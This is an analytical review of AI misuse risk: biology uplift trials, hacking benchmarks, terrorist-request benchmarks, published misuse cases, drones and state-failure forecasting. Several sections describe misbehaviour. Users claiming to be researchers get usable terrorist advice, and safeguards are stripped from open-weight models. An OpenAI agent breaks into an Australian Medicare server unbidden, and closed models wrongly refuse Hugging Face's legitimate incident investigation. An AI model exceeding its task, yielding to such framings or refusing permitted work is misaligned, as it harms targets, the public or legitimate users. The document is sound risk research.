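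Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested more people on a wider range of work. Their 57 novices answered difficult biology questions and completed computer-based tasks from eight sets, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI could use several leading models and compare the answers. Across all the tasks, they were an estimated 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The usual improvement in raw scores was smaller than this estimate, since scores rose only about fourfold even on the set with the largest gain.

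Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets that allowed this comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores. More surprisingly, the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. Some participants evidently ignored good answers or asked poor questions. Nearly 90 per cent said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

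Participants in the trial knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, and a few found some of the questions online. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a fourfold difference. The bigger limitation is that answering questions correctly is only a small part of making anything.

AI also helps experts plan. In 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of 33 biologists with doctorates. Plans written with AI earned an average of 64 per cent of the available marks, compared with 37 per cent for plans written with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

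Newer AI agents can complete some of this computer work on their own. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three tasks that require both biology and programming. Every agent beat the median expert on all three, although the agents did worse where a task required new reasoning instead of published methods. Benchmarks like this one are becoming less useful for tracking danger, because models get nearly everything right on the easier ones. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing tasks no longer give useful information, and that recent gains came mostly on hard tasks thought to matter for real risks.

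### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Until 2025, published trials with hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer, or lasted only a short time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial with 153 people in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. None had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. About half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off, and the rest had the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone and used harmless materials for five tasks that simulated the work of making a virus. They had no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items.

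Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three central tasks, the study's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 people without it. Both groups did far worse than anyone had predicted.

| | Finished with AI | Finished with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
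| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect. With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a factor of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

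Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had committed to in advance.

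Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with access to AI found AI less useful at the end than near the beginning. Four in ten of them never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. People who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, which makes lack of effort a less likely explanation for the result.

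Bad advice was part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examined the conversations and notebooks from one of the central tasks. The task had a planning stage, which participants could do on a computer, followed by a practical stage. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 went into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29, or 41 per cent, succeeded. Clumsy laboratory work had looked like the main obstacle in the original analysis because only 12 of the 56 completed the task.

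That figure may be too high for novices in general, because the people who arrived at a workable plan were probably more careful in the laboratory too. If the same rate did apply to all 60 people who requested materials, correct advice would have roughly doubled successes, from 12 to about 25. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect later trials to find more uplift. Their reanalysis makes this likely for the planning stage, but 59 per cent of the people with a workable plan still failed.

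*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, infers from the two large trials that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The difference is probably real, but the trials also used different people and tasks, so the ratio of their results doesn't measure how much practical skill matters.

### Hacking

Computer attacks have no equivalent of the laboratory stage, because an agent that can write an attack can usually also run it, see why it failed and try again. Government testers have therefore concentrated on what models do alone. AISI reported in December 2025 that leading models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. By the summer of 2026, the strongest models were completing AISI's simulated attack on a company network in more than half of their attempts, and Kimi K3 completed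 it occasionally.

These tests have no human participants and no comparison group, so they do not measure uplift directly, but they do allow a rough estimate for a novice. Someone who could never break into the simulated network unaided would succeed at close to the model's own rate, provided that they had a way into the network and could set the agent up and leave it to work. With K3, that would be about 10 per cent per attempt.

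AI saves time for an expert who could already complete the attack, and lets them attack more targets. Suppose a specialist needs 20 hours to break into one company network. With AI agents, the same person could start attacks on 50 networks in a morning and spend the remaining hours on the few where an agent got stuck. The number of victims would rise even if the specialist's chance of breaking into any one network hardly changed. A trial that scored each participant on a single network would miss most of this effect.

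Agents have also broken into real systems. *IA y terrorismo*, from the technology site Enter.co, reports that one of Google's Gemini agents hacked three companies during a controlled test. OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. These cases are stronger evidence of ability than a simulation because real companies have live systems and staff. However, the agents were leading developers' own, and a criminal with a rented server would have a weaker model and less computing power.

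AI also helped the defenders in the Hugging Face case. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the company used Chinese open-weight models to investigate the break-in because advanced closed models wrongly flagged its questions as an attempted attack and refused to help.

### What models will tell a terrorist

A model's refusals protect only against people who cannot get round them. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, distinguishes the most help a model could give, which depends on its ability, from the help it will give, which depends on its safeguards. The article reports a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works against terrorist activity online. The pilot covered 27 models, and about a third of their responses would have given an attacker usable help, according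 to *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, the group's July 2026 announcement of the results.

In October, the organisation published a much larger second edition. Its researchers tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them. They wrote about 200 requests that a terrorist might make, on subjects from radicalisation to mass-casualty attacks, and worded each one in three ways, for a total of 627 prompts. The user admitted to being a terrorist in one version, described a clandestine operation in another, and claimed to be a safety researcher in the third.

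Of the 134 ranked models, 81 (about 60 per cent) failed, 51 gave some useful advice without failing, and two, both from Anthropic, provisionally passed. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 overall. A model that gave a complete answer to one such request in 200 would have a 39 per cent chance of failing a test that contained 100 of them. A failed model may therefore refuse nearly everything, but an attacker who asked it 100 such questions would have the same chance of getting a complete answer.

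The stated purpose of a request strongly affected whether models gave a usable answer. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that users who said they were terrorists got one just under 2 per cent of the time, while those who said they were safety researchers got one 16.9 per cent of the time. Nobody had to prove that they were researchers. The figure for declared terrorists is an average, and some models did worse. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that 24 models gave at least one complete answer to a user who had announced an intention to cause mass harm.

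Unaltered open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones. But users can remove their safeguards cheaply, and the altered copies rarely refuse. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 97 before alteration and about 3 afterwards. All 13 altered models in the test failed, answering between 87 and 92 per cent of the requests, according to the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT's *Колко лесно могат да бъдат заобиколени защитите на изкуствения интелект срещу тероризъм?* (2026). In 2024, an altered copy of a new model took more than 24 days on average to appear online. The average is now under three days, so a developer's safeguards protect against determined users only very briefly.

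The benchmark records only what a model will provide, so none of these figures measures uplift in the sense used in the trials. It has no comparison group with a search engine, and no participant tries to carry out the advice. The report acknowledges that the results do not show whether anyone could use the answers. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, will answer almost anything once altered, but it is small and old enough to get many technical answers wrong. A more capable altered model with the same score of 3 would be more dangerous.

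Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that people should not take "altered" to mean "harmful", because refusals also block legitimate work, as they did when his company investigated its break-in. That is a fair objection to judging a model by its refusals alone, but it does not weaken the finding that refusals offer almost no protection once a model's weights are public. An attacker is then limited mainly by what the model knows and what the attacker can do with it. Hong and colleagues switched off the safety filters in their trial, so their results already describe people using models without them.

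### What the designs leave out

Hong and colleagues gave participants in the laboratory trial working equipment and a stockroom, deliberately excluding the work of buying materials and setting up a laboratory. They also split the process into separate tasks, so no participant had to carry out a whole project, and they simplified some of the tasks. A real attacker would have to buy the materials, set up a laboratory and complete the whole process without these simplifications, then produce enough of an agent and deliver it to its victims.

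An attacker would also have to do the work secretly, whereas nobody was trying to catch the people in the trials. A trial participant can leave failed experiments on the bench and ask for more supplies after ordering the wrong ones, but each extra order an attacker places gives a supplier another chance to become suspicious.

Some of the omissions make the trials understate the danger. Participants worked for hourly pay and a bonus, had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) and could not study at home under the rules. A committed group could practise for two years, bring in a member with laboratory experience and learn to use the models properly. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, adds that other people may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. But few people have the patience for a long project that could put them in prison, and a trial of paid volunteers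 cannot measure how many attackers would give up.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the omitted steps. Suppose an attack requires a sound plan, materials, competent laboratory work and secrecy, and a novice has an independent 10 per cent chance of managing each, so the chance of managing all four is one in 10,000. If AI raises the chance of a sound plan to 90 per cent, an attack becomes nine times as likely to succeed, but the chance is still only nine in 10,000. If AI also raises the chance of competent laboratory work to 50 per cent, the overall chance rises to 45 in 10,000.

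With 100 attempts a year, the yearly chance of at least one success would be about 1 per cent without AI, 9 per cent with better plans, and 36 per cent with better laboratory work as well. A large uplift in planning found in a trial is therefore a real increase in danger, even if nearly every novice still fails. These chances would be far lower if only one person a year made the attempt, and no uplift study measures how many people try.

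### Whether practical skill still stops most attackers

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as noticing that a dish of cells looks unhealthy. If weapons depend heavily on such skill, a model that explains things well will not turn many novices into attackers. The laboratory trial is the best evidence for this view. Its participants had powerful models, a stocked laboratory and eight weeks, and about 95 per cent did not finish the central tasks. There is also no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own or carried out unsupervised laboratory work to make a dangerous biological agent. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* acknowledges this but argues that AI could reduce the practical barriers.

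Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of SecureBio, object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure in weeks or months. By their estimates, learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months or years, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022.

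The details of the laboratory trial partly support them. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI. Participants struggled more with a task that involved a good deal of planning on a computer. The models gave bad advice on that planning, and newer models make fewer mistakes there. This suggests that some of the failures attributed to a lack of manual skill were due to a lack of knowledge. Still, very few of the same novices completed all three central tasks with eight weeks and internet access, so basic skills may be hard to combine even if each is easy to learn.

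Agents could also help with the harder skills on Jia and colleagues' list. A novice who cannot tell why an experiment failed can show an agent the results, and the agent can compare explanations and suggest the next test. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that agents can already carry out some design work with little help. It adds that they let experts test many more designs, and that future automated laboratories might take over some of the physical work. The evidence so far comes mainly from computer-based tasks and from projects in which trained scientists did the laboratory work. It shows that agents can plan and correct mistakes when someone competent reports results to them accurately, but a novice may be unable to provide such reports.

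That is a reason to worry more about people who already have some training. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts will become dangerous earlier than help for novices and matters more for the worst outcomes. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and has already passed the practical obstacles that stopped most people in the trial. Experts are much rarer than novices, and most have careers to lose, but a group that recruited one would get much more from a model than a lone amateur would. METR notes that trials with expert teams would be harder to run than novice trials, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to score.

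AI agents have already removed much of the need for practical skill in hacking. In biology, a lack of practical skill still stopped nearly all novices in 2025, but this is weak evidence about what they could do with the models of late 2026. A new trial would help but would be slow. The 2025 trial took $1.9 million and four people working full-time for more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. METR proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each model in between. It recognises that this works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which nobody can do for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

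## Case records: how criminals, insurgents and terrorists have used AI and drones

### Aum Shinrikyo

In the 1990s, long before AI could help, the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to buy a laboratory, hide it from the police and release what it made. Volunteers in the uplift trials did not have to do any of this. Aum had about 10,000 followers in Japan and probably hundreds of millions of dollars in assets. Its scientists included Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, and Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in virology.

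The sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied an apocalyptic war, and his followers built a factory to make about 70 tonnes of the nerve agent sarin. They never came close to that amount. In June 1994 they released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. In March 1995 they released it on Tokyo subway trains, killing 14 and injuring thousands. (Both totals include victims who died years later.)

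Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons killed nobody. In 1993, members sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo roof, but they had grown a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. Their attempts to make botulinum toxin also failed. The sarin factory leaked and injured its own workers. When a newspaper reported traces of sarin near the sect's compound in January 1995, the sect got rid of its stock. Two months later, expecting a police raid, it hurriedly made an impure batch, which the attackers released by piercing plastic bags with umbrellas.

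Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo for a study published in 2011. They found that Asahara's absolute authority helped launch and fund the weapons programmes, but distorted how his followers developed the weapons and judged their progress.

A capable AI model might have caught the mistake with the anthrax. It would have helped less with leaking pipes, a hurried schedule or a leader nobody dared to contradict. The subway death toll also understates the danger, because the sect was trying to disrupt a raid with what it could make in a few days. On the other hand, Aum had several years, plenty of money and very little interference from the police, who at first suspected a local resident of the Matsumoto attack. Few groups today could expect so much freedom. The Japanese state was never close to failing. Police raided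 the sect's buildings two days after the subway attack and arrested Asahara within two months.

### What AI companies have caught

Companies that run closed models can read suspicious users' requests, and several now publish their most serious cases. Anthropic (2025) described an extortion campaign in which an AI agent did work that would otherwise have needed a team of operators. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, four of which are in the table.

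| Who acted | What the AI did | What people did | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Searched for exposed passwords, explored victims' networks and copied data | Set goals, demanded payment and sold data | Over a terabyte taken from one technology company; data on about 200 customers taken from another |
| One French-speaking political activist | Helped write a new attack on WordPress websites and ran scouting agents | Chose the political targets | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets; a searchable site exposing members of a political movement |
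| Chinese-speaking spies, including two undergraduates | Looked for flaws in security products around the clock | Designed the system and took part in break-ins | Student data and citizens' addresses stolen; about 50 organisations targeted |
| A Chinese app company | Played more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps | Made video calls to reassure suspicious users | At least 25,000 people drawn into conversations in two weeks |

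In one ShinyHunters attack, the intruders went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. A person directed every step of some of the most serious break-ins, so more automation did not always mean more damage.

Anthropic concludes that AI has given small groups abilities that only states used to have, and that intent now distinguishes attackers more than skill does. Its cases support part of this, since the activist did alone what would recently have needed several specialists. But the attacks relied mainly on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and machines without the latest updates, and most of the victims were companies, websites and political organisations. One group claimed that it could control the current in an energy company's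 car chargers. None of the attacks caused anything like a long blackout or left a government unable to pay its police.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes the clearest early case of criminals using AI to find a new software flaw. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that no fix yet existed, in a popular tool for managing computers over the web. It let criminals who already had a valid password skip the second step of a two-step login. They planned to use it against many victims at once. Google warned the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the campaign in time. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered them.

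Google had high confidence that AI helped to find the flaw, though it did not see the conversation with the AI. It inferred this from the attack script, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Those clues are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that one found the flaw. However, Google notes that language models spot this kind of faulty logic more easily than older scanning tools do.

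Automation then advanced quickly. In September, Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported Google's account of a criminal who used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign in under six hours, stealing thousands of passwords and other credentials. Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system in real use. By November, it had found one, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. The program, called exploit_agent, compared popular web software before and after each security fix to identify what had been repaired, then wrote and launched an attack. It seems to have targeted French media, entertainment and education sites.

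ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports an FBI warning that criminals had downloaded ARTEX, a free program designed for testing security, and used it against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others since at least August. Such tools are fast, but they leave obvious traces that defenders can use to catch them.

Fraud needs less technical skill than hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI stopped a network in Cambodia that was using ChatGPT to run investment and romance scams and impersonate the police. Scams like these can ruin people and feed corruption, but a government can survive a lot of fraud.

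### Terrorists, weapons builders and biologists

Known terrorist use of AI is much more modest. Police in Las Vegas said that the soldier who blew up a truck outside a hotel on New Year's Day 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He shot himself, and the blast caused a few minor injuries. The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had also consulted an AI program, according to the FBI. He killed himself and injured four others. Both men might have found what they needed with a search engine. The benchmark tests of terrorist requests measure what models will provide, so these cases are better evidence of what lone attackers manage to do.

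Anthropic also found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. They also had plans for a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. They test-fired a guided rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they produced a working weapon, but it found that they had built simulation software they could use without Claude. Anthropic did not name the group. The Houthi movement has controlled most of northern Yemen for a decade, so the group may have been backed by something close to a government.

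The users in the biology cases were working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes. Anthropic described five research projects that could support the development of biological weapons, including work on bird flu in mammals and the redesign of toxins. It did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and the same knowledge could help with vaccines, painkillers or early warning of a pandemic.

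Claude helped some users more than others. On the bird flu project, safeguards limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that these models did mostly clerical work. In another case, the much stronger Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The proposal aimed to weaken a virus, so the safeguards allowed it.

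Controlling access proved difficult. One service disguised the location of dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned its accounts in May, but the operator returned within days and later used other companies' more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. These cases show that trained researchers want AI for sensitive work and will hide who they are to get it, but none involves a terrorist group doing such work.

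### Why most known cases involve closed models

*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, finds that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models, even though anyone can download an open model for free and remove its safeguards.

This is partly because closed models are easier to monitor, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out. Suppose criminals ran 1,000 operations with closed models and 1,000 with open ones. If developers caught 10% of the closed-model operations and investigators traced 1% of the open-model ones, the public record would contain 100 closed-model cases and 10 open-model cases.

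But criminals also seem to prefer closed models, because they go to a lot of trouble to get them even though free models are available. In 2026, Google's incident responders dealt with several break-ins by thieves who wanted the victim's AI account. The worst cost their victims up to $1 million, and some ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day, according to NTN24. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to reach an unreleased version of Claude, but failed. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group had found that underground services claiming to have their own AI really ran on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed.

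That preference may not last. Most of Anthropic's cases date from before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in late July, when the open models available to criminals were weaker. Some users already combine the two kinds. The exploit_agent program could call leading commercial models and models on its owner's machines, and a Chinese military researcher connected targeting software built with Claude to a model on a private network. Anthropic saw the second case only because the researcher was also using Claude. RUSI wants Britain to settle how its surveillance laws apply to open models before serious criminals use them routinely.

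### Drones

Drones are the clearest recent example of a military technology reaching armed groups. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to figures cited in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. If attacks continued at the same rate, the total for 2023 was about 520. Better reporting may explain some of the rise, but it is very unlikely to explain a hundredfold increase in three years.

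The attacks continued after that count ended. In August 2024, Mexico's defence minister acknowledged that bombs dropped by cartel drones had killed soldiers. In October 2025, drones carrying explosives hit a prosecutor's office in Tijuana. American officials detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the Mexican border in the second half of 2024. Cartels use drones there mainly to watch patrols and carry drugs, so that number is not comparable with the count of attacks. Bombing has emptied villages in Michoacán and Guerrero. The state had often already lost much of its control there, and drones made it more dangerous for soldiers to return.

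In the Sahel, JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, has dropped explosives from commercial drones since 2023. Mali's army has much larger Turkish drones, which supported its recapture of the northern town of Kidal in 2023. Anthropic found that one subscriber, probably an independent consultant, had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards, and the subscriber removed a step that checked for legal authorisation before the system compiled a file on a phone's owner. Anthropic banned the subscriber's account, but this did not shut down the system, which runs on local models. A weak state may get better at watching its citizens while still struggling to control its territory.

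Yemen's Houthis have drones that can fly more than 1,000 kilometres. In July 2024, one killed a man in Tel Aviv. From late 2023, the Houthis attacked more than 100 merchant ships with missiles, drones and explosive boats. They sank four of them by July 2025, and the attacks drove much of the world's shipping away from the Suez Canal. But Iran supplied many of the designs and parts, and the Houthis could tax people and run factories in the territory they held. Their success shows what an armed group can do with a state's support, so it is a poor guide to what a militia could do with downloaded software alone.

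After the military coup of 2021, Myanmar's rebels learned to build armed drones using commercial parts, 3D printers and online instructions. The drones helped them overrun dozens of army posts in an offensive that began in October 2023. Their advantage lasted a year or two, until the army, which had more money, bought large numbers of Chinese drones and jamming equipment. By late 2025 the army had retaken several towns. In Syria, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham used drones in the offensive that took Damascus in 2024, and did not lose its advantage in this way.

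Almost none of this required AI. In most of these attacks, a person flew the drone by watching video from its camera. The Houthis' long-range drones generally fly to coordinates that someone enters before launch. With AI guidance, a pilot can pick a target and let software steer the drone for the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the radio link. A fully autonomous drone would also choose the target. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* concludes that human skill is what has spread from war zones so far. It mentions reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, but notes that the rise in cartel attacks began earlier.

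AI guidance would help armed groups because jamming is one of the main defences against their drones and good pilots take time to train. In 2026, a small team that Anthropic thinks were Russian freelancers made some progress towards it. They used Claude to write software for a swarm of exploding drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but had not shown that the swarm would work in battle. The team claimed to have Russian government funding, which Anthropic could not confirm. It had technical training and probably links to a university, so the case is evidence of what skilled amateurs can attempt.

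### The race to fix PHP

An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers published fixes for two flaws, which set attackers racing to exploit the flaws before site operators updated their software.

Attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs, and Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* warns that tools like exploit_agent leave defenders much less time to install the fix. If attackers could turn a fix into a working attack in six hours, a site that took three days to install it would be exposed for 66 hours. If they needed a week, the same site would be safe. Once attackers need only six hours, getting faster helps them little. Cutting their time to one hour would add only five hours of exposure, while installing the fix two days earlier would remove 48.

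AI also made extra work for the defenders. NTN24 reported that hundreds of supposed attack programs, probably written by AI, appeared online after the PHP fixes came out. Security staff had to work out which were real while also looking for actual break-ins. A government facing such an emergency every week would be overstretched even if it stopped every attack.

New flaws are also appearing more often. According to Google figures reported by NTN24, zero-days averaged 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, before jumping to 22 in August. One month is too little to establish a trend, and defenders may have found some of the flaws with their own AI tools.

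### An intrusion with no hostile sponsor

In the early morning of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Nobody had told it to attack anything. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency. It then got the Medicare server to run its commands, and it read parts of internal files and created a small test file.

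OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and the direct damage was slight. The delays in alerting the government were more worrying. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, but did not email the Australian government until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is also investigating why its systems failed to detect the break-in.

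For 83 days, Australia did not know that anyone had entered the server. If its staff had noticed in June, they might reasonably have suspected a foreign spy agency, since an unexplained test file could look like preparation for a later attack. Australia had no reason to expect a war, and the culprit was an American company that eventually admitted the intrusion. A government in a border crisis would have less time to investigate and more reason to blame its rival, and a catalytic war could start that way.

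### Gaps in the record

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are its most notable and not typical misuse. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its transparency page, and described only a few dozen operations in detail. Most of the bans were probably for much less serious breaches, such as using Claude from an unsupported country, but outsiders cannot check how Anthropic chose the cases it published. Google promoted its security product when it announced its November findings. Both companies have reasons to make the threat look serious and their response look effective, although Anthropic admitted that its safeguards let through some of the requests for rocket and surveillance software.

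Failures are missing from these records too. A gang that gives up after a week of bad answers is unlikely to appear in a threat report, and companies often can't follow an operation once it leaves their service. This makes AI look more useful to attackers than it is. The records also omit successful operations that nobody detected, especially those run on open models. That omission has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which gap is larger.

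The records also have no comparison group. ShinyHunters was stealing data on a huge scale before AI agents could help. Cyprus Mail's list of earlier Australian breaches includes the 2022 thefts of data on 9.5 million customers of the telephone company Optus and 9.7 million of the insurer Medibank, both before ChatGPT existed. A large theft by someone using AI is therefore weak evidence that AI made it possible. To measure the difference AI made, investigators would need to know how many similar groups attacked similar companies in the same months without AI, how long they took, and how often they got in.

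## Historical data: what makes states fail and what armed groups gain from it

Unlike reports of AI misuse, studies of state failure have a comparison group, because most countries stay stable in any given year. The best-known of these studies is *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, who did the work for a CIA-funded task force.

### How researchers count failures

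Writers call countries weak, fragile, failing, failed or collapsed without agreeing on the differences. Just Security's *Terrorism and the Threat of Weak States* uses the first four terms for the same condition, and its examples include Yemen, Libya and Sudan. But to study what comes before failure, researchers need to define it as an event with a date.

Goldstone and colleagues therefore counted outbreaks of political instability. These included civil wars that killed at least 1,000 people in total and about 100 or more a year. They also included genocides, mass killings of political opponents, and "adverse regime changes", such as the collapse of central authority in Somalia or a sudden turn from democracy to dictatorship. If events in one country overlapped or came less than five years apart, the researchers counted them as a single episode.

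They found 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than half a million people, or about one for every 53 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). Many episodes were much milder than state failure. They include France in 1958, when the Fourth Republic fell, and Britain from 1971 to 1982, because of the violence in Northern Ireland. Both states kept collecting taxes and running courts. A forecast of instability is therefore a forecast of serious political trouble, which only sometimes ends in state failure.

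### A forecasting model and its false alarms

Goldstone and colleagues had usable data for 117 outbreaks. They matched each one with three countries from the same region that were stable at the time, and compared conditions in the four countries two years before the outbreak. They tested many variables and kept four.

| Warning sign | Comparison | Odds of instability |
|---|---|---|
| Type of government | Partial democracy with factionalism, against full autocracy | About 37 times as high |
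| Conflict nearby | Four or more neighbours with major internal conflicts, against fewer | About 22 times as high |
| Infant mortality | Country at the 75th percentile, against one at the 25th | About 7 times as high |
| Discrimination | State discriminates heavily against a minority, against no such policy | About twice as high |

Factionalism means that rival blocs treat national politics as winner-take-all and refuse to compromise. Full democracies and full autocracies were much more stable. Infant mortality is probably more a sign of poverty and bad public services than a cause of revolt. The figure for neighbours is very uncertain because only 11 of the outbreaks happened in countries with so many conflicts around them.

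Goldstone and colleagues tested the model by ranking the world's stable countries by risk for each year from 1995 to 2004. Eighteen of the decade's 21 outbreaks happened in countries that the model had placed in the riskiest fifth two years earlier. But the riskiest fifth contained 251 country-years, so the other 233 warnings were false alarms. A country with a warning had about a 7 per cent chance of an outbreak in the forecast year, compared with 0.3 per cent for a country without a warning. Some of the false alarms were only early, since the team estimated that almost half of the countries entering the riskiest tenth would become unstable within five years.

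The test was also not fully independent, because the four variables had been chosen using data that ran up to 2003. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues found in *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019) that the model's accuracy peaked in the decade used for the test and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time, which is a good reason not to assume that a pattern from 1955 to 2003 will hold in a world with advanced AI.

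### Why the model says little about weapons

None of the four warning signs measures rebels' weapons. Goldstone and colleagues' published list of rejected variables includes mountains, oil exports, young populations and the share of people in the army, but no measure of weapons technology.

Comparing failed states with stable ones would struggle to detect the effect of a weapon that both had. Suppose a cheap new rifle had reached every country in a region in 1969 and doubled the yearly risk of civil war from 2 to 4 per cent. The stable countries chosen for comparison would have had the rifle too, so it could not have explained why their neighbours failed. The same would be true of an AI model that people everywhere can download.

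A technology with a large effect everywhere should change the total number of outbreaks. That number fell from 35 in 1965–74 to 17 in 1995–2003, even though the number of countries grew and assault rifles and portable rocket launchers spread very widely. Better weapons for rebels therefore do not always bring more failed states. But the end of the Cold War also cut off money and arms to many rebel movements, so we cannot use these totals to separate out the effect of the weapons.

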